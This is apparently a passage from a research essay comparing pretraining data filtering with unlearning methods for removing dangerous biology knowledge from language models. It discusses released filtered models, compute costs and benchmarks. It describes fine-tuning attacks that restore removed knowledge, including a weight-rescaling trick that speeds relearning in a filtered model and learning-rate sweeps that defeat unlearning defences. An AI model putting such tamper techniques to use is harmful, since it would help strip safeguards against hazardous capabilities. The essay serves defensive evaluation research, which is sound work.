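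Only Glarou and Jaggi's study came entirely from a university. Lee and colleagues worked through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and several also belonged to American universities. The charitable funders Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund supported Lee's part. Shilov, who was also at Imperial College London, worked through an Anthropic fellowship programme and had several of the company's staff as co-authors. Rathi was at Stanford and Anthropic and had support from both MATS and the Anthropic fellowship, while Radford was independent.

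People with university posts did much of this work, but often with money, colleagues or GPUs from outside their universities. That help could matter even when a single run took little compute, because a study needs dozens of runs. Rathi and Radford thank a colleague for compute support and estimate that their project would have taken about ten times as long without it.

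## What unlearning papers compare against since filtered models were released

O'Brien and colleagues released their models when they published their filtering study in August 2025, so anyone can now download a 6.9B model pretrained on filtered text, along with its unfiltered control. They offered the models as a test-bed for unlearning algorithms, and their blog post called comparing such algorithms with filtering "a promising direction". If the price of pretraining was the only thing keeping filtered models out of unlearning papers, those models should have started to appear in the papers after the release.

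### What the free models save

Pretraining the filtered and unfiltered models took about 31,000 H100-hours. A lab that downloads them needs compute only for its own experiments. It can apply a new unlearning method to the unfiltered model, then run the same fine-tuning attack on the unlearned model, the filtered model and the original unfiltered one. The lab can calculate from the three scores what share of filtering's protection the new method provides.

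Testing a model on the biology questions takes minutes on one GPU. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took 34 GPU-hours, about a thousandth of the GPU time used to pretrain the pair of models, and a lab could learn a lot from a much shorter attack. The release also includes models that combine filtering with circuit breaking, so a researcher can check whether a new method adds anything to filtering.

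The saving only helps researchers who move their experiments to these models. Many of the published scores for RMU and its successors are for Zephyr-7B, so a fair comparison would require rerunning those methods on the unfiltered 6.9B model. Finding good settings takes several runs. In one example in *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it took up to seven, and changing the model or dataset required another six. Each run took 10 to 37 minutes on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. At six half-hour runs per method, retuning seven older methods would take 21 hours. A 6.9B model would need longer, but a group that already does unlearning research would probably have enough compute.

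### What the models can't be used for

The released models know fairly little about dangerous biology. On the robust version of the WMDP test, the unfiltered model scored only about nine points higher than the weakly filtered one. If a lab mismeasures its own method's score by two points, its estimate of how much of filtering's protection the method provides will be off by about 22 percentage points. Labs can therefore use the two models to tell a method that fails completely from one that works nearly as well as filtering, but not to tell two similar methods apart.

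The models also have no instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests and hold a conversation. Researchers can test them on exam questions, but the models are a poor starting point for studying whether an unlearned model refuses politely or remains a useful assistant. They all have the same architecture, handle only text, and differ only in what they learned about one subject, so researchers can't use them to measure how well filtering would work for cybersecurity or copyrighted books.

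Researchers also can't adjust the filter in a finished model. Glarou and Jaggi set their token filter's rate at 15% so that it would harm general text prediction about as much as DETER did at the smallest model size. They could then compare how well the two methods resisted fine-tuning. A researcher who wanted to match the harm this way with O'Brien and colleagues' models would have to choose from the few filter settings used to train them.

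O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and the two mixtures of training text, but as a precaution they withheld the documents that the filters removed. A method like DETER needs those documents and has to run during pretraining, so a downloaded model could only serve as a comparison.

### Two studies that used the models

A few keyword searches of arXiv found two papers from 2026 with experiments on the released models, but such searches can easily miss others.

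*Bergson* (2026) presents a software library for data attribution, which estimates how much each piece of training text contributed to what a model can do. In one example, the researchers fine-tuned the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from WMDP's biology forget set, and traced its performance on the robust questions back to individual tokens. To check the result, they retrained the model without the 10% of tokens that seemed most influential. Its loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they left out a random 10%.

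A filtered model suits this experiment because it starts with little relevant knowledge, so most of what it learns must come from the new text. The technique might eventually help researchers build more precise filters, but the experiment doesn't compare filtering with unlearning.

The other study challenges the main finding of O'Brien and colleagues. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, changed how easily the models could be fine-tuned without changing what they could do. In each attention layer, a model compares tokens by multiplying a list of numbers called a query, $q$, by another called a key, $k$. If someone multiplies all the weights that produce queries by $\alpha$ and divides all those that produce keys by $\alpha$, the result stays the same:

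$$(\alpha q)\cdot(\alpha^{-1}k) = q\cdot k$$

The model therefore gives the same answers as before, apart from tiny rounding errors, but fine-tuning affects it differently. With plain gradient descent, a step now has $\alpha^2$ times less effect on the query weights and $\alpha^2$ times more on the key weights, measured on their original scale. Rescaling these weights takes one pass through them and requires no data or training.

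Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the strongly filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP biology for 293 updates, with three random seeds:

| Model | $\alpha$ | Median updates to first reach 60% training accuracy | Final training accuracy | Final held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
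| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling made the filtered model learn the training examples as quickly as the unfiltered one. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model learn them more slowly than the filtered one, although the unfiltered model had lost no knowledge. Rosati and colleagues describe the tamper resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found as "simply artifacts of the parameterization", but they later limit their conclusion to these runs and this length of attack.

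Held-out accuracy is a better measure of learning than training accuracy, which can rise because a model memorises answers. Rescaling closed about 60% of the held-out gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. The remaining six points could be due to chance, since the results varied a lot between seeds, or they could reflect missing knowledge. An attacker could rescale an unfiltered model too, so the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each. Slowing down the unfiltered model would not be a real defence, because an attacker can reverse the change as easily as the developer made it. The attack was also short, at 293 updates compared with O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps.

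Even so, the experiment shows that a short attack doesn't cleanly measure how much a model knows. Rosati and colleagues argue more generally that removing information from a model can't guarantee that it will relearn slowly. They describe a model with useful features in its lower layers and a final layer whose weights are all zero. It gives the same output for every input, so nobody can extract an answer from it, but in one version a single training step restores the behaviour. Similarly, a filtered model might learn features from ordinary biology that help it learn dangerous virology faster.

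Outside testing like this is one of the main benefits of releasing the models. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the best results in tests by other groups are only around several hundred steps. The 10,000-step result for filtering also comes from the group that built the filters.

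### New methods, old comparisons

Neither study uses a filtered model to judge a new unlearning method. Several other papers from 2026 still use the older set-up. These papers came from searches for recent work on the standard benchmarks, and two are by largely the same team, so they can't show how common the practice is.

One of these is by Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*. Their method uses a quantity called free energy to estimate whether a model has a confident answer:

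$$E = -T\log\sum_{v} e^{z_v/T}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score the model gives to each possible next token $v$, and $T$ is a constant. If the model scores some token highly, the energy $E$ is low. Training raises the energy on forget text and keeps it low on retain text. When someone uses the model, a program checks the energy of each answer and replaces it with a refusal if the energy is too high. An attacker with the weights could leave out this check, although the training would still have changed the model.

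Yang and colleagues tested their unlearning method on Zephyr-7B for WMDP, and on ICLM-7B and Llama-2-7B for MUSE. They compared it with seven others that also change an already trained model, including RMU and NPO. On TOFU, they added four methods that rely on prompts or a separate detector. None of these comparisons includes a model pretrained on filtered text.

All the methods in their WMDP comparison, including their own, lowered Zephyr's biology score to between 25% and 28%, so that score barely distinguishes them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored 40% to 41% on the standard biology test, so filtering would look like the worst method unless the researchers also attacked the models. Researchers who treat 25% as the target therefore have little reason to include a filtered model, even a free one.

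The comparison also shows how much a baseline's results depend on its settings. In the WMDP paper, RMU lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by one point and left its biology score at 31.2%. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, RMU lowered the biology score to 25.6% but also lowered the MMLU score by nine points. Their own method lowered the MMLU score by about six points. It did better than this version of RMU, but part of the difference may come from how strongly they applied each method.

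Their main TOFU table also has no row for a model that never saw the forgotten authors. The compute needed for pretraining can't explain this omission, since Maini and colleagues designed TOFU so that producing such a model takes only a short round of fine-tuning.

*UnlearningSoup*, from September 2026, starts from the same families of models and applies its technique to seven existing post-training methods. It tries to reduce the cost of tuning them by averaging the weights of several unlearned models, with more weight on the better ones:

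$$w_i = \frac{P_i}{\sum_j P_j}$$

where $P_i$ is the performance of model $i$. Evaluating an average takes less than five minutes on all measures and a few seconds on one, whereas training another model takes at least ten minutes. Yang and colleagues report that their approach makes the search for good settings 2.4 to 3.3 times as efficient. A field that finds it worthwhile to save a few half-hour runs is working on a very different scale from pretraining.

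To measure performance, they use a deviation score:

$$\text{DS} = 100\sqrt{F^2 + (1-R)^2}$$

Here $F$ measures how much the model still shows of what it should forget, and $R$ measures how much it shows of what it should keep. The best possible score requires $F = 0$, but a model that never saw the forgotten text may still have $F$ above zero, as MUSE's retrained model showed. Comparing with such a model would show when a method has pushed $F$ too low.

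A filtered model would be more useful for papers that claim resistance to relearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares NPO with and without a technique called BECON, using Zephyr-7B and WMDP's biology material. After fine-tuning on 60 samples, the NPO model's unlearning score fell from 0.74 to 0.37, while the model with BECON still scored 0.64. BECON helped, but nobody can tell from these numbers how close it came to filtering.

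They also don't show how well BECON would resist an attacker who tried many settings. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports fine-tuning attacks on several well-known unlearning methods, also on WMDP biology. None of the methods could prevent relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates. At learning rates below $10^{-6}$, the attacks never converged within 510 steps, so a researcher who tried only one such rate could have mistaken a weak attack for a strong defence.

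The word "filter" can be misleading in unlearning papers. *ICCU* (2026) includes "filter-based unlearning" among its comparisons on TOFU and WMDP, but the filter is a language model that reads each incoming question and decides whether to refuse it. The model that answers the questions keeps everything it learned in pretraining.

### When a filtered model is the wrong comparison

Many unlearning papers have a good reason not to use O'Brien and colleagues' models. If a company has to delete one customer's records from a model it already runs, it needs to know how completely each method removes the records, how much it damages the model and how long it takes. Comparing these methods with a model that never learned virology wouldn't provide that information.

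The ideal comparison for deletion is a model retrained without the deleted records. Researchers working on image classifiers still use this standard. For example, *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) tests methods that remove 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images, and says a good method should give results close to a retrained model's. TOFU offers a similar comparison for language models.

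Other papers focus on doing as little damage as possible to a closed model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces K-FADE and acknowledges that it doesn't resist full fine-tuning. But a company can save the change K-FADE made to the weights and reapply it after a customer fine-tunes the model. In the paper's WMDP tests, this restored much of the unlearning effect and worked better than reapplying the changes made by other methods. A company that controls the weights could use this without knowing how long a filtered model would withstand an attack.

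The argument is weaker when a paper presents unlearning as protection for an open-weight model. A developer who hasn't yet trained the model can choose filtering, unlearning or both, and needs to know which option lasts longer under the same attack. Researchers use WMDP to study both this kind of protection and deletion, so using it doesn't by itself determine whether a paper needs a comparison with filtering. A paper that claims its method resists relearning should include a filtered model if a suitable one exists, but a paper about deletion can reasonably leave it out.

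### Researchers who train their own filtered models

Filtered baselines are more common in papers on methods that act during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi trained filtered and unfiltered models at all four of their model sizes. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with both a weak and a strict filter. These researchers had to pretrain models anyway, so a filtered baseline only required another run with the same code.

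Small models also let researchers test more than one subject. Shilov and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia experiment with articles on the military and warfare in place of biology, and used history, biography and transport to check for damage to related knowledge. As with biology, their method removed more of the unwanted knowledge than either filter at the same loss on the text it was meant to keep. Repeating the experiment with 6.9B models would have required at least one more full pretraining run.

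Both groups designed their experiments around pretraining, so they had a reason to include filtering even without the release of a larger pair of models. Their papers are therefore weak evidence that the release changed what researchers compare against.

### Public and donated computing

Public research computers could be used to train more pairs of models, but they have so far played a limited part in large filtering experiments. O'Brien and colleagues used the British cluster Isambard and GPUs donated by CoreWeave for fine-tuning attacks and developing filters, but not for pretraining.

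Switzerland's programme could support much larger experiments. Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s in 2024, and a group with 1% of them could pretrain a filtered 6.9B model and its control in 13 days. The United States also gives researchers access to computing through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). O'Brien and colleagues' acknowledgements mention neither programme. Glarou and Jaggi work at a Swiss university, but they needed at most five GPUs at a time.

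A group that has never run a large cluster may need more than GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues thank the company Prime Intellect for its quick help with hardware problems during pretraining. An academic group would need similar help, or its own engineers, to keep more than a hundred GPUs working together for days.

Open training text has already helped filtering research. O'Brien and colleagues used the public DCLM corpus and the published Pythia architecture, and both Glarou and Jaggi and the token-filtering study used FineWeb-Edu. Because O'Brien and colleagues also released their training mixtures and settings, another group could remove text about hacking from the same corpus and pretrain only one new model. Their unfiltered model could serve as the control, provided it has learned enough about hacking for a filter to make a difference. Reusing it would save more than 15,000 H100-hours.
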